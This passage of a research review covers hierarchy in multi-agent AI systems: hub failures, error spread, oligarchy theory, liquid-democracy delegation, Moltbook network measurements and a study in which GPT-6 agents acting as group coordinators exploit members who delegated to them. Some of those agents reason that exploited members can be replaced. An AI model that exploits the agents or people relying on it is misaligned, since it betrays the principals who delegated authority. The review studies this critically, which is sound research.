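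Kim and colleagues estimate that n agents need about 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.72 turns, which gives 24 turns for 3 agents and 157 for 10. On a budget of 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have only about 30 tokens per turn, and the researchers conclude that teams have a hard ceiling of three or four agents. The evidence for that ceiling is weak because they fitted the formula to averages for whole layouts, which mixes the effect of team size with that of layout. In separate runs with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. A larger budget would presumably also raise the ceiling.

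The paper's failure rates also differ much less than its error amplification figures. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, centralized teams 53.7% and single agents 53.4%. The amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralized teams, come from an analysis of the tokens in the run logs that estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. The independent agents' results suggest that a team needs some way to check its work. But decentralized teams, in which agents check one another, failed slightly less often than centralized ones, so the checker doesn't have to be a hub.

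Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule held for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark they checked on two software benchmarks. However, the effect is no longer clearly significant in their regression once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The regression picked the best layout for 87% of the configurations held out from the fit, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. If the 45% rule is right, today's much stronger models should need teams for fewer of these tasks.

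Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in a web-browsing test. In all three model families, centralized teams did better with strong workers than with a strong coordinator. That seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that coordinators cause most failures. The two results could fit together if coordinators fail mainly because of overload, which a stronger model would not fix, but in Zhu and colleagues' main benchmark the success rate ranged from 7% to 44% depending on which model coordinated, so ability clearly mattered there. How much a coordinator's ability matters probably depends on how hard the task is to plan.

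### A hub that stops

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two networks that each had 10,000 members and 20,000 links. One grew by preferential attachment and had hubs. The other was linked at random, so most members had about the same number of links.

When 5% of members failed at random, the average shortest path in the network with hubs didn't change, because most members had few links and little depended on them. When the researchers removed the 5% with the most links, the average path doubled. The network broke into small fragments once they had removed the top 18%. The network without hubs broke up at 28%, and it made little difference whether they removed members at random or started with the best connected. A map of the Internet from that time, with 6,209 nodes, broke apart after losing only its best-connected 3%.

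A network with many hubs can therefore lose several of them and stay connected, but a star falls apart when it loses its center. Shortcuts across a hierarchy also help keep a network connected. Dodds and colleagues' multiscale network began to break apart only after they removed the top four of its six levels, or about 4% of its members.

The agents that others contact most are not always the ones a network most depends on to stay connected. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) reports a removal test on a network recorded on the agent platform Moltbook. The largest connected part still had a relative size of 0.98 after the 1% of agents that others contacted most were removed, but only 0.75 after removal of the 1% that contacted others most. An operator who looked only at in-degree would have missed the agents whose removal did more damage.

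These tests measure whether the members are still connected, but not whether the remaining ones can handle the work. Suppose two coordinators have eight workers each and answer in 3 minutes on average. If one stops and its workers turn to the other, the remaining coordinator receives 80 requests an hour but can handle only 60. Either coordinator can take over for the other only if they have at most 11 workers in total. The remaining coordinator also needs the permissions of the one that stopped and a saved record of what it was doing.

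Tests with language-model teams have mostly avoided this problem. Dochkina's groups recovered within a round of losing a hub, but every agent was already linked to all the others. *Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (2026) forced some of the reasoning agents to time out or return invalid output. Smaller backup models took over and the system kept working, but the coordinator was left running throughout. Agents did lose coordinators in OpenAI's July 2026 test.

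### A hub that keeps working but is wrong

When a hub stops, other agents soon notice because they get no replies, but a hub that passes on errors still replies on time. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a task sent to the wrong specialist still produces a plausible answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs, of which 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. The median error passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly went wrong. In the CaptainAgent system, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task. In Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents didn't use it.

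More links let messages take another route when a hub stops, but they also give errors more ways to spread. In the two star-shaped frameworks in *From Spark to Fire*, an error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% and 15.9% of agents, because it had to get past the coordinator first. In frameworks where all agents receive one another's messages, an error spread through almost the whole group within three steps. A coordinator can contain its workers' errors, but its own errors spread to everyone.

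A hub can also mislead a network without malfunctioning. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents first settled on a shared convention, and researchers then added agents that stuck to a different one. Overturning the convention never took more of these added agents at hubs than at random positions. A monitor that checks for crashes, invalid output or hacked agents would not flag them. A standby coordinator that runs on the same model and reads the same context may not help either.

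## How delegated authority accumulates and when members can withdraw it

A coordinator that passes on errors does less harm if the agents that depend on it can take back the work and decisions they delegated. Social scientists have asked for more than a century why members of human organizations so often lose this power over leaders they chose. More recently, researchers have measured how delegated votes pile up on a few people and studied when the threat of members leaving keeps a leader honest.

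### Rule by a few, with or without formal leaders

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from the 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels attributed members' loss of control mainly to the size of their organizations. Ten thousand party members can't meet and debate every question, so they leave most business to representatives. At first they control these representatives tightly. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and a negotiator needed a written mandate signed by every member. Some early English unions chose representatives by rotation or by lot.

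The work then becomes more complicated and requires skills that few members have. Members now see only summary reports, and leaders come to treat their office as a right. Michels concluded that every organization tends towards oligarchy, or rule by a few, and that leaders gain power as the organization grows.

Only part of this argument carries over to AI agents. A thousand agents can exchange messages without gathering in one place, although every message uses tokens. An agent that runs on the same model as the coordinator needs no training to replace it, but lacks the coordinator's memory of earlier work. An agent that holds the only full record of a project could therefore become as hard to replace as a party official.

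Michels wrote about organizations with formal offices. Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) described groups in the American women's liberation movement that had none, because they rejected leaders on principle. Circles of friends ended up running these groups, since they talked between meetings and consulted one another before decisions. Background, personality and free time determined who got into a circle, and competence mattered little. Freeman argued that the groups could not take away the circles' power because they had never granted it.

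Freeman thought a group without formal structure could work well if it was small and homogeneous, had one narrow task, communicated constantly and had more than one person who could do each job. A few copies of one language model working on a single project meet most of these conditions. For larger groups, Freeman recommended that members assign authority openly for specific tasks, spread it widely, rotate it and hold those who have it accountable. Formal rules would give everyone else a way to challenge the informal circle, though they wouldn't abolish it.

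### Closed ranks on 683 wikis

Michels and Freeman both argued from organizations they knew. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested Michels's claim on wikis, websites that visitors can edit. They started with the largest 1% of wikis hosted by the company Wikia, removed some with corrupted data, and followed the remaining 683 week by week until April 2010. Wikis are a hard test for the theory. Administrators can delete pages and block users, but the software sets no limit on their number, and appointing another takes no resources.

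The larger a wiki grew, the less likely it was to appoint new administrators. If the number of registered contributors doubled and everything else stayed the same, the odds of an appointment in a given week fell by about 14%. As wikis grew, administrators also made more of the edits to pages about rules and policy and undid more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill take these reversals as a sign that the administrators' interests had diverged from those of the members.

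The last two effects are very small. In the article's text, administrators' policy edits rise by 3% and their reversals by 5% for every 1% of growth in contributors, but the coefficients in its table are 0.025 and 0.045, which correspond to 0.025% and 0.045%. At those rates, doubling the number of contributors would raise policy edits by about 2% and reversals by about 3%. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that this amounts to a fraction of an edit per week on a typical wiki. A reversal can also be a sound editorial decision. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that early leaders keep the formal positions than that they act against members' interests.

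Some wikis stayed more democratic than others. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how one Wikipedia policy developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy on Wikipedia.

### How votes add up along a chain

An administrator's authority on a wiki is harder to measure than a delegate's authority in a liquid democracy, where each person can vote directly or hand the vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four people. Persons 2 and 3 delegate to person 1, and person 4 delegates to person 3. Person 1 then votes with a weight of four, although only two people chose person 1 directly.

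In general, an agent's weight is 1 plus the weights of all agents that delegate directly to it. In-degree counts only direct delegations, so it may not reflect this accumulation at all. If ten agents form a chain in which each delegates to the next, no agent has an in-degree above 1, but the last one casts all ten votes.

The German Pirate Party began using the liquid democracy platform LiquidFeedback in 2010. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyzes more than three years of the platform's records, which cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and almost 500,000 votes. Members could delegate their votes on all issues, in one policy area or on a single issue, and could take them back at any time.

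Most voters held no delegations, while 38 held more than 100 at some point. Incoming delegations became more unequally distributed over the years, as measured by the Gini coefficient. At first, members often delegated to each other in different policy areas, but delegations increasingly went to "super-voters", who didn't delegate back. According to an article in Der Spiegel that Gölz and colleagues quote, one man's "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office.

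Super-voters seem to have had less effect on results than this implies. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. But this comparison assumes that the people who delegated would otherwise not have voted. If they had voted themselves, more results might have changed, because they often disagreed with the people they chose. Before delegating, they had voted the same way as their future representative 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random voters.

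Kling and colleagues also distinguish between being able to decide a vote and actually doing so. Voters whose weight was large enough to decide an outcome reversed it in only about a third of those cases. Kling and colleagues think that public voting and the risk of losing delegations restrained these super-voters. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn that super-voters may later use the power they have held back.

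Weight is also an imperfect measure of power. Suppose three voters have weights of 5, 4 and 1, and a proposal needs more than half of the total weight to pass. The voter with 5 needs only one of the others to win, and those two can't win without the voter with 5. The voters with 4 and 1 therefore have the same power.

### Naming two possible representatives

Gölz and colleagues propose that each person who delegates may name two people they trust, and that the system choose between them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one person low. They reject a cap on how many votes one person may hold because people could get around it by copying the ballot of someone they favor, which would hide the concentration without reducing it.

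To test this, they modeled a growing group. Members join one at a time, and each delegates with probability p or else votes directly. With a single choice, made uniformly at random among earlier members, the first member's expected weight after t arrivals is about

t^p / Γ(1 + p)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If half the newcomers delegate, this comes to about 113 votes after 10,000 arrivals and 1,130 after a million.

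Voting weight concentrates here even if newcomers don't favor members who already hold many votes. A newcomer may choose an obscure member, but if that member has already delegated, the vote passes to whoever is at the end of the chain. A member who already represents many others is therefore more likely to receive the next vote.

With two choices, the system follows both chains to their ends and gives the vote to whichever final voter currently has less weight. Gölz and colleagues prove that the largest weight is then

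log₂(ln t) + a bounded term

with a probability that approaches 1 as the group grows. The first term is 3.2 for 10,000 members and 3.8 for a million. The theorem leaves the size of the bounded term open, so it shows how slowly the largest weight grows but doesn't give its exact value.

The improvement is so large because a heavy voter gains weight only when both of a newcomer's choices lead to heavy voters. If a tenth of all choices lead to voters above a certain weight, only one newcomer in a hundred makes two such choices. If only a hundredth lead to voters above some higher weight, the figure is one newcomer in ten thousand.

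The theorem requires newcomers to choose uniformly and independently among earlier members, so delegations cannot form a circle. The system must know everyone's current weight. In simulations with 5,000 members, the benefit was nearly as large when the probability of choosing a member was proportional to one plus the number of delegations that member had already received. When the probability was proportional to the square of that number, the benefit disappeared, because 99% of those who delegated named the same person twice, nearly always the heaviest voter.

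The system also has to pick the voter with less weight. If it picks between a newcomer's two choices at random, the result is the same as with one choice when newcomers choose uniformly, and slightly worse when they favor popular members. A third choice adds little benefit.

Concentration can also make liquid democracy less likely than direct voting to find the right answer, as earlier work proved under certain assumptions. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proved that other, arguably more realistic ways of choosing representatives keep concentration within limits with high probability. Whether a chain of delegation becomes dangerous therefore depends heavily on how people or agents choose their representatives.

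### Where tasks differ from votes

Queues limit how many tasks one agent can take on, but a representative with 1,000 votes does no more work than one with a single vote. Rights to approve or spend accumulate much as votes do. If 50 agents each allow a purchasing agent to spend up to $100 on their behalf, it can spend up to $5,000 and may have little extra work to do.

Unlike votes, tasks can also change as they are passed down the chain. An agent may do half a job and pass on the rest, or misunderstand the job and pass on something else. A voter can withdraw a delegation before the count, but an agent can't take back an order that its coordinator has already placed and paid for.

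The two-choice method suits tasks well, since researchers first studied it in load balancing, where a system sends each job to the less busy of two servers. But the method doesn't account for skill. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person trusts both candidates, and they try only to keep the largest weight low. The less busy of two agents may have a short queue because other agents have found that its work is bad.

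### When the threat of leaving works

Power stayed concentrated in the Pirate Party and in wikis, even though party members could take their votes back and wiki contributors could leave whenever they liked. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) work out when the possibility of leaving should restrain a leader.

Suppose 30 agents need a data service that costs κ = 60 credits per round. Each agent can pay for it alone or join a group of m agents that splits the cost equally. One agent in each group, the center, makes decisions for the others. Handing over control costs each of the other members ℓ credits per round, for example because the center's choices suit them less well than their own. Joining a fairly run group is worthwhile if the saving covers this cost:

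κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, or m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

If ℓ is 36, a group needs at least three agents, including the center.

The center can also exploit a member, which transfers d credits per round from that member to the center. For instance, the center might buy on the member's behalf from a supplier that pays the center a commission. Members must stay for a lock-in period of L rounds. After each round, the whole arrangement continues with probability δ. At the end of the lock-in, an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α.

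A center that exploits one member from the start of a lock-in period can expect to gain

d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ)

If the member leaves, the center's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. The expected loss is therefore

αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) / (1 − δ)

Exploitation doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition

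m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group that meets this condition accountable. Members save more in a large group, but the center loses less when one of them leaves. It loses 10 credits per round in a group of 3, but only 0.07 in a group of 30.

### A worked example

Let α = 0.8, κ = 60, δ = 0.9 and d = 2, with a lock-in of three rounds. The center gains an expected 5.4 credits by exploiting one member. The expected loss is 6.2 credits in a group of eight, so the center does better to treat everyone fairly, but it falls to 4.9 credits in a group of nine, where the center does better to exploit a member. The largest accountable group therefore has eight agents, so 30 agents need at least four groups to keep every group accountable.

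A longer lock-in gives the center more rounds to profit before anyone can leave:

| Lock-in (rounds) | Largest accountable group | Fewest groups for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 10 |

With a lock-in of 24 rounds, the largest accountable group has two agents. If ℓ is 36, nobody gains by joining a group that small, so no group is both worth joining and accountable. Detection has a limited effect because the size limit grows only with about the square root of α. With a lock-in of three rounds, halving α from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the largest accountable group from eight agents to six.

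Groups above the limit can still exist and may be good for their members, since the savings can outweigh some exploitation. The limit also makes two assumptions that matter in the simulations: that nobody replaces a member who leaves, and that the member would have stayed if the center had treated it fairly.

### Cycles of concentration and departure

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents over 20 lock-in periods. All the agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models in the study. The settings were κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. Under the theory, groups of three to seven agents are both worth joining and accountable, so 30 agents would form five to ten groups.

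Five simulations started centralized, with one randomly chosen agent as the center, in charge of all the others. The other five started with independent agents, one of which became a center after volunteering. At the end of each period, exploited members had to leave. The remaining agents then decided whether to stay, leave, run a group or join one. An agent that had left a center couldn't rejoin it at first, but before each later choice it had a 50% chance of regaining that option.

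Several centers coexisted at times in all ten simulations. The researchers counted a period as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven members, and 117 of the 200 periods qualified. This definition is easily met, since two groups of three are enough even if the other 24 agents are alone or in one large group. Agents spent only 24.6% of their time in groups of three to seven after a centralized start, and 29.2% after a decentralized one.

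Agents joined large groups to save on costs, the center exploited some of them, and those members left to join or start other groups, which grew and repeated the cycle. Some groups formed this way reached 14 members, twice the theoretical limit.

The formula helps explain why large groups break up. If nobody who leaves is replaced, a center that starts with all 30 agents under these settings gains most by exploiting 23 of them at once, losing them and keeping the other seven. After that, the center loses more than it gains by exploiting another member.

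Members gained little from delegating. After the first period, centers exploited them in 52.9% of their rounds as members in simulations with a centralized start and 42.2% in those with a decentralized start. An unexploited member gains 0.4 − 1/m per round compared with being alone, and exploitation reduces that gain by 0.4. In a group of five, a member therefore breaks even if the center exploits it half the time. Centers captured 91.9% of the total gains from cost sharing after a decentralized start and 104.4% after a centralized one, so in the centralized case members were collectively worse off than if each had paid alone.

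Five pairs of simulations are too few to be sure that the starting point made this difference. Members lost overall in four of the five simulations with a centralized start and in none of their counterparts. If the starting point had no effect, the four pairs that differed would all differ in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The comparison of gains also appears to include the first period, when the initial center had 29 members to exploit, so part of the difference may come from that period rather than from a lasting effect.

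### Luna and Sol in the same position

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna agents had faced after the start, with the same histories and options. Sol's answers didn't affect the simulations.

| Decision | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers to become a center | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Starts to exploit more members, all groups | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| The same, in groups of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
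| The same, in groups of more than 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |

The first row covers 4,551 situations and the second covers 1,988. Almost every agent wanted to lead, so willingness to lead is little help in predicting how an agent will treat its members. Both models exploited members more often above the theoretical limit than within it, as the theory predicts, but neither came close to treating members fairly in every group within the limit.

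In groups of two, both models exploited their only member almost every time, even though under the formula centers should be most careful there, because losing that member would double their costs. The threat of leaving does little to deter the center, since the member has good reason to leave even if the center treats it fairly, unless others join. The member pays 0.5 for the service and loses 0.6 in control, a total of 1.1, compared with the 1 it would pay alone.

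Sol's and Luna's written explanations emphasize different consequences of a member's departure. In the 440 situations where Sol exploited a member and Luna didn't, a statistical analysis of recurring themes gave the future losses from members leaving an average weight of 67.3% in Luna's explanations and 3.3% in Sol's. Turnover, including the arrival of newcomers who replace those who leave, had a weight of 64.5% for Sol and 15.0% for Luna. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that such explanations don't necessarily reveal what caused a decision.

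Sol's expectation fits these simulations better than the formula does, because centers often found new members. But Sol's timing was sometimes poor. An exploited member has to leave at the end of the lock-in whether exploitation began in round one or round four, so a center that starts late gets fewer payments for the same loss. The two models started in round one about equally often, and much of Sol's additional exploitation came in rounds two to four.

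In about 240 other situations, Luna exploited a member and Sol didn't. When Luna did exploit, it chose 82% of the available members, compared with 74% for Sol. The 1,988 situations all came from the same ten simulations, so they are not independent tests. Because Sol never played a full simulation, nobody knows whether a population of Sol agents would have more exploitation or would avoid exploitative centers sooner.

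### A game that offers exploitation every round

Every agent was instructed to maximize its own total payoff and told that all the others were doing the same. In each round, a center with members it wasn't yet exploiting had to choose which of them, if any, to start exploiting, under the neutral name "alternative treatment". It was also asked to calculate what it would gain. The rates therefore describe how the models behave when they are told to play selfishly and are offered exploitation as an option. They can't show how often a coordinator instructed to serve its members would exploit them, or whether it would look for a way to do so if none were offered.

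The simulations support the narrower conclusion that leaving restrains a center only if the loss lasts. Exploitation remained common even though exploited members always left. A center has little reason to stop exploiting members if it expects to replace those who leave.

Members here also had fewer defenses than agents in a real network might have. They couldn't warn one another, and each had a record only of its own exploitation. They could see a group shrink, but not whether its members had left because of exploitation or because they had found a cheaper group. If agents could compare their experiences, a center that exploited one member could also deter others from joining, which the formula doesn't account for.

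## What has been measured on Moltbook, an open network of agents

Moltbook is a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Much as on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. People may only read. The forum gave researchers their first chance to study how attention spreads among thousands of agents outside an experiment.

A typical account belongs to an agent that runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an owner adds Moltbook to the agent's skills and confirms ownership by email and a post on X. From then on, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it. It checks the feed and may comment or post.

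Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups within days, but most of those accounts never posted. The largest dataset, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers about 185,000 active agents. Many agents soon left. In a 40-day study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% of the agents that took at least five actions had gone silent at least two days before the study ended.

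Most of the detailed measurements of Moltbook date from its first six weeks, before Meta bought it. Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). By October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to build a "large-scale Muse network" out of Meta's personal agents (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*).

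### Turning comments into a network

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, draws an arrow from each commenter to the agent whose post or comment they answer. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it, A answers B, and C also replies to B, the three arrows run from B to A, A to B, and C to B. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, follow the same rule.

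*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) had data only on direct comments on posts, so its network would contain just the arrow from B to A. This difference affects reciprocity, the share of arrows matched by one in the opposite direction. If an author answers every comment under a post, those replies appear in Holtz's network but not in Price and colleagues'.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) builds a different kind of agent network, linking two agents if both took part in the same burst of activity. A burst is at least five agents acting on one post or comment within ten minutes, and the average burst on a post involved nearly nine. A burst of nine agents creates 36 links, even if none of them replied to another.

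### How unequal attention was

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Concentration | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Jan 27–31 | 6,159 | Gini coefficient of 0.839 for posts and comments written; ten communities have 85.1% of posts | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | Up to Feb 2 | 17,417 | Top 10% receive nearly half of incoming interactions | – |
| Li and colleagues | Up to Feb 4 | 22,021 | One community has 70.2% of posts | 12.9% |
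| Price and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 8 | 15,083 | Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received, 0.601 for posts written | 1.0% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 26 | 11,874 | Top 1% have 29% of engagement and 45.76% of betweenness | – |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 120,811 | Top 1% receive 43.5% of upvotes | 3.3% |

The studies covered different parts of the forum and counted different things, so their figures don't form a time series. In each study, though, a small minority got much of the attention.

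The top tenth's share of incoming interactions, which Hou and Ji call extreme, is less striking than it looks because a growing network can easily reach such a share. In the basic Barabási–Albert model of preferential attachment, the oldest tenth of members receives about 53% of incoming links. If newcomers chose partners at random, the oldest tenth would still receive about 33%, because its members have been available the longest.

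The Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes depends partly on a few suspicious counts. Price and colleagues recorded a post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl covers the same dates, but its most popular post has 7,858, perhaps because Moltbook had corrected the count or removed the post. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, Price and colleagues' coefficient falls to 0.837, but attention remains more unequally distributed than posting.

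### Why a few agents hold the connecting positions

In MoltGraph's agent network, the top 1% of agents by number of links had only 12.34% of all links, while the top 1% by betweenness had 45.76% of all betweenness. A small example shows how this can happen. Fifty agents comment on one post in a burst, 50 comment on another, and only one of the 99 agents comments on both. That agent has 98 links and each of the others has 49, so it has 2% of all links. But every shortest path between the two groups runs through it, which gives it 100% of the betweenness.

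The shared agent got this position by commenting on both posts. It may not have passed anything from one group to the other, and neither group needed it to, since every agent could read both posts. High betweenness therefore doesn't make an agent a gatekeeper on a public forum. It would be a better sign of gatekeeping in a network where agents can reach a specialist only through an intermediary.

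In Li and colleagues' reply network, the connectors were mostly the agents that wrote to many others. An account's betweenness correlated at 0.875 with the number of agents it had addressed, but at only 0.410 with the number that had addressed it. One account had 16,879 links in a network of 22,021 agents. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* reports a consistent result from a removal test on Moltbook data, in which removing the busiest senders did more damage than removing the agents that others contacted most.

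Price and colleagues also made two rankings of accounts, one by how widely they commented on prominent accounts and one by how much attention they attracted from active commenters. The two top-20 lists had no account in common. Accounts of the second type are called "authorities" in this method, but the term refers only to the comments they receive, not to whether others follow their decisions.

### Comparisons with human networks

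Hou and Ji report that Moltbook has about as many links as a human network of its size would have. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also found patterns familiar from human platforms in activity, popularity and how quickly attention to a post fades. But upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, which is not the case on human platforms.

Moltbook differs most clearly from human social networks in its lack of conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that post authors returned to comment in only 8.6% of the Moltbook threads that had comments, compared with roughly 30–40% on Reddit. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30–70% in some human online networks, well above any of the Moltbook figures. Other comparisons are less direct. Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure of 22% for Twitter counts users who follow each other, which doesn't require conversation. Holtz notes that the average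 path between agents, at 2.91 steps, was slightly shorter than on Facebook in the early 2010s, but Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and the Moltbook network had 5,981 agents.

### A heavy tail need not be a power law

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are much more common than they would be under, say, a bell curve. A power law, where each doubling of the number of links cuts the share of agents by the same factor, is only one such shape. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, the cuts get steeper. The two can be hard to tell apart:

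| Links | Share of agents, power law | Share of agents, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 50% | 50% |
| 20 or more | 25% | 31% |
| 40 or more | 13% | 16% |
| 80 or more | 6% | 7% |
| 160 or more | 3% | 2% |
| 320 or more | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 640 or more | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In a sample of a few hundred agents, only a handful would have 320 links or more, so the difference would be easy to miss. Software will fit an exponent to either column, so a fitted exponent alone is no evidence of a power law.

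The standard test generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law. The p-value is the share of them that lie at least as far from the fitted curve as the real data do, so a low value counts against the power law. MoltGraph's three networks have exponents between 1.95 and 2.83 and p-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore advise against claiming a pure power law. With thousands of agents, though, the test can detect small departures from a power law, so a low p-value doesn't show how bad the fit is.

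The distribution of upvotes in Price and colleagues' data does not follow a power law. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but their curve has a slope of about −0.26 below 10 upvotes, −0.97 from 10 to 1,000, and −0.36 above that. The shallower slope at the top means that the most popular accounts received more upvotes than the middle of the distribution would suggest.

A poor fit doesn't rule out preferential attachment, which produces a pure power law only under particular rules. MoltGraph's agent network also doesn't grow the way the basic model assumes, since one burst of nine agents gives each of them up to eight new links at once. Tracking whether agents with more attention later gain more of it would provide better evidence. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of posting accounts averaged 1,692 upvotes, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter. But the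 early accounts had more time to collect votes and less competition, and Moltbook may have promoted some of them.

### Who was behind the accounts

The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that anyone with basic technical knowledge could post on the forum by posing as an agent. People staged one of its most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to call on others to develop a secret language. Owners also write their agents' instructions, which is why Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI.

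One person can also run many Moltbook accounts by opening a separate X account for each, so counting agents per X handle can't rule out bot farms. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were none because only eight of the 106,916 X handles linked to agents had more than one agent. However, 71.1% of those handles had a default picture and no biography, as throwaway accounts would.

In a more serious case, 2,328 of the 11,874 agents in MoltGraph share the X handle of Moltbook's creator, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to maintenance and testing. The ten agents whose posts drew the most comments all have this handle. One of them, eudaemon_0, also ranks first in both Li and colleagues' and Price and colleagues' rankings by PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to attention from prominent accounts. If the ownership data are right, the forum's best-known hubs may owe their position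 to its operator, though the data don't show who decided what those agents wrote. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded system-linked accounts when they checked how much bursts raise a post's visibility, but they don't report concentration figures without those accounts.

Default settings partly explain why posts are concentrated in one community, m/general, which held 63.4% of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. It was the only community that appeared in the code examples of Moltbook's instruction files, and 64.1% of its posts were automated messages for creating crypto tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues put its share at about 23% without those messages, but they removed them only from m/general's count, not from the forum's total. Removing them from both counts gives 38%, so m/general would still be by far the largest community.

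### Attention, payment and authority

These networks consist of comments, which don't assign tasks and often aren't even responses. A classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the message pairs that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, and 34.1% of the messages in Holtz's sample were exact duplicates. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leading agents derive authority from providing useful services, such as helping others connect to the platform. Their data show that many agents commented on these accounts, but not that any agent used the services or followed the accounts' decisions.

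Studies disagree on whether agents with more karma, Moltbook's reputation score, also have more followers. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in a sample of 3,050 posts, and took it as a sign that agents trust others with a proven record. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' much larger dataset, the correlation was 0.001, and the account with the most karma had written four posts.

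Hiring and payment would be better evidence of dependence. Li and colleagues describe posts about marketplaces where agents hire one another for jobs such as collecting data and pay in their own tokens. They studied only the posts and didn't check whether anyone did a job or was paid. Price and colleagues saw a similar burst of interest from February 4, when a hackathon brought posts about wallets and escrow to the community m/usdc. That community then drew about 3% of daily comments.

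The closest thing to a record of payments is Zerhoudi and colleagues' list of 12,470 Ethereum addresses that appeared on Moltbook. Of these, 3,529 had a transaction history. An address may belong to an agent's owner, a token project or a scam, and its history doesn't show what a payment was for. To count hires, researchers would have to match a request, an acceptance, a result and a payment between two identified agents. None of these studies did this, and the number of agents on Moltbook that have hired another is unknown.

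Agents can hold formal power as maintainers of communities. The agent that maintained the most had 7 of the 870 communities in MoltGraph, so this role was far less concentrated than attention. It is unclear whether maintainers used their powers or whether other agents complied.

The best evidence of authority on Moltbook concerns the people who ran it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of the instruction files with what agents did before and after each change. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they fetched every 30 minutes. Some of the before-and-after comparisons are weak. New agents' first-day activity fell by 88% after a rule limited them to 3 posts and 20 comments that day. But they then averaged 3.57 posts, which is above the limit, and hardly any comments, so a different kind of account had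 probably started to arrive. Still, whoever edited the checklist could change what thousands of agents did within the hour, and that person doesn't appear in a network built from agents' comments.

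## The hierarchy that isolated agents built during an OpenAI test in July 2026

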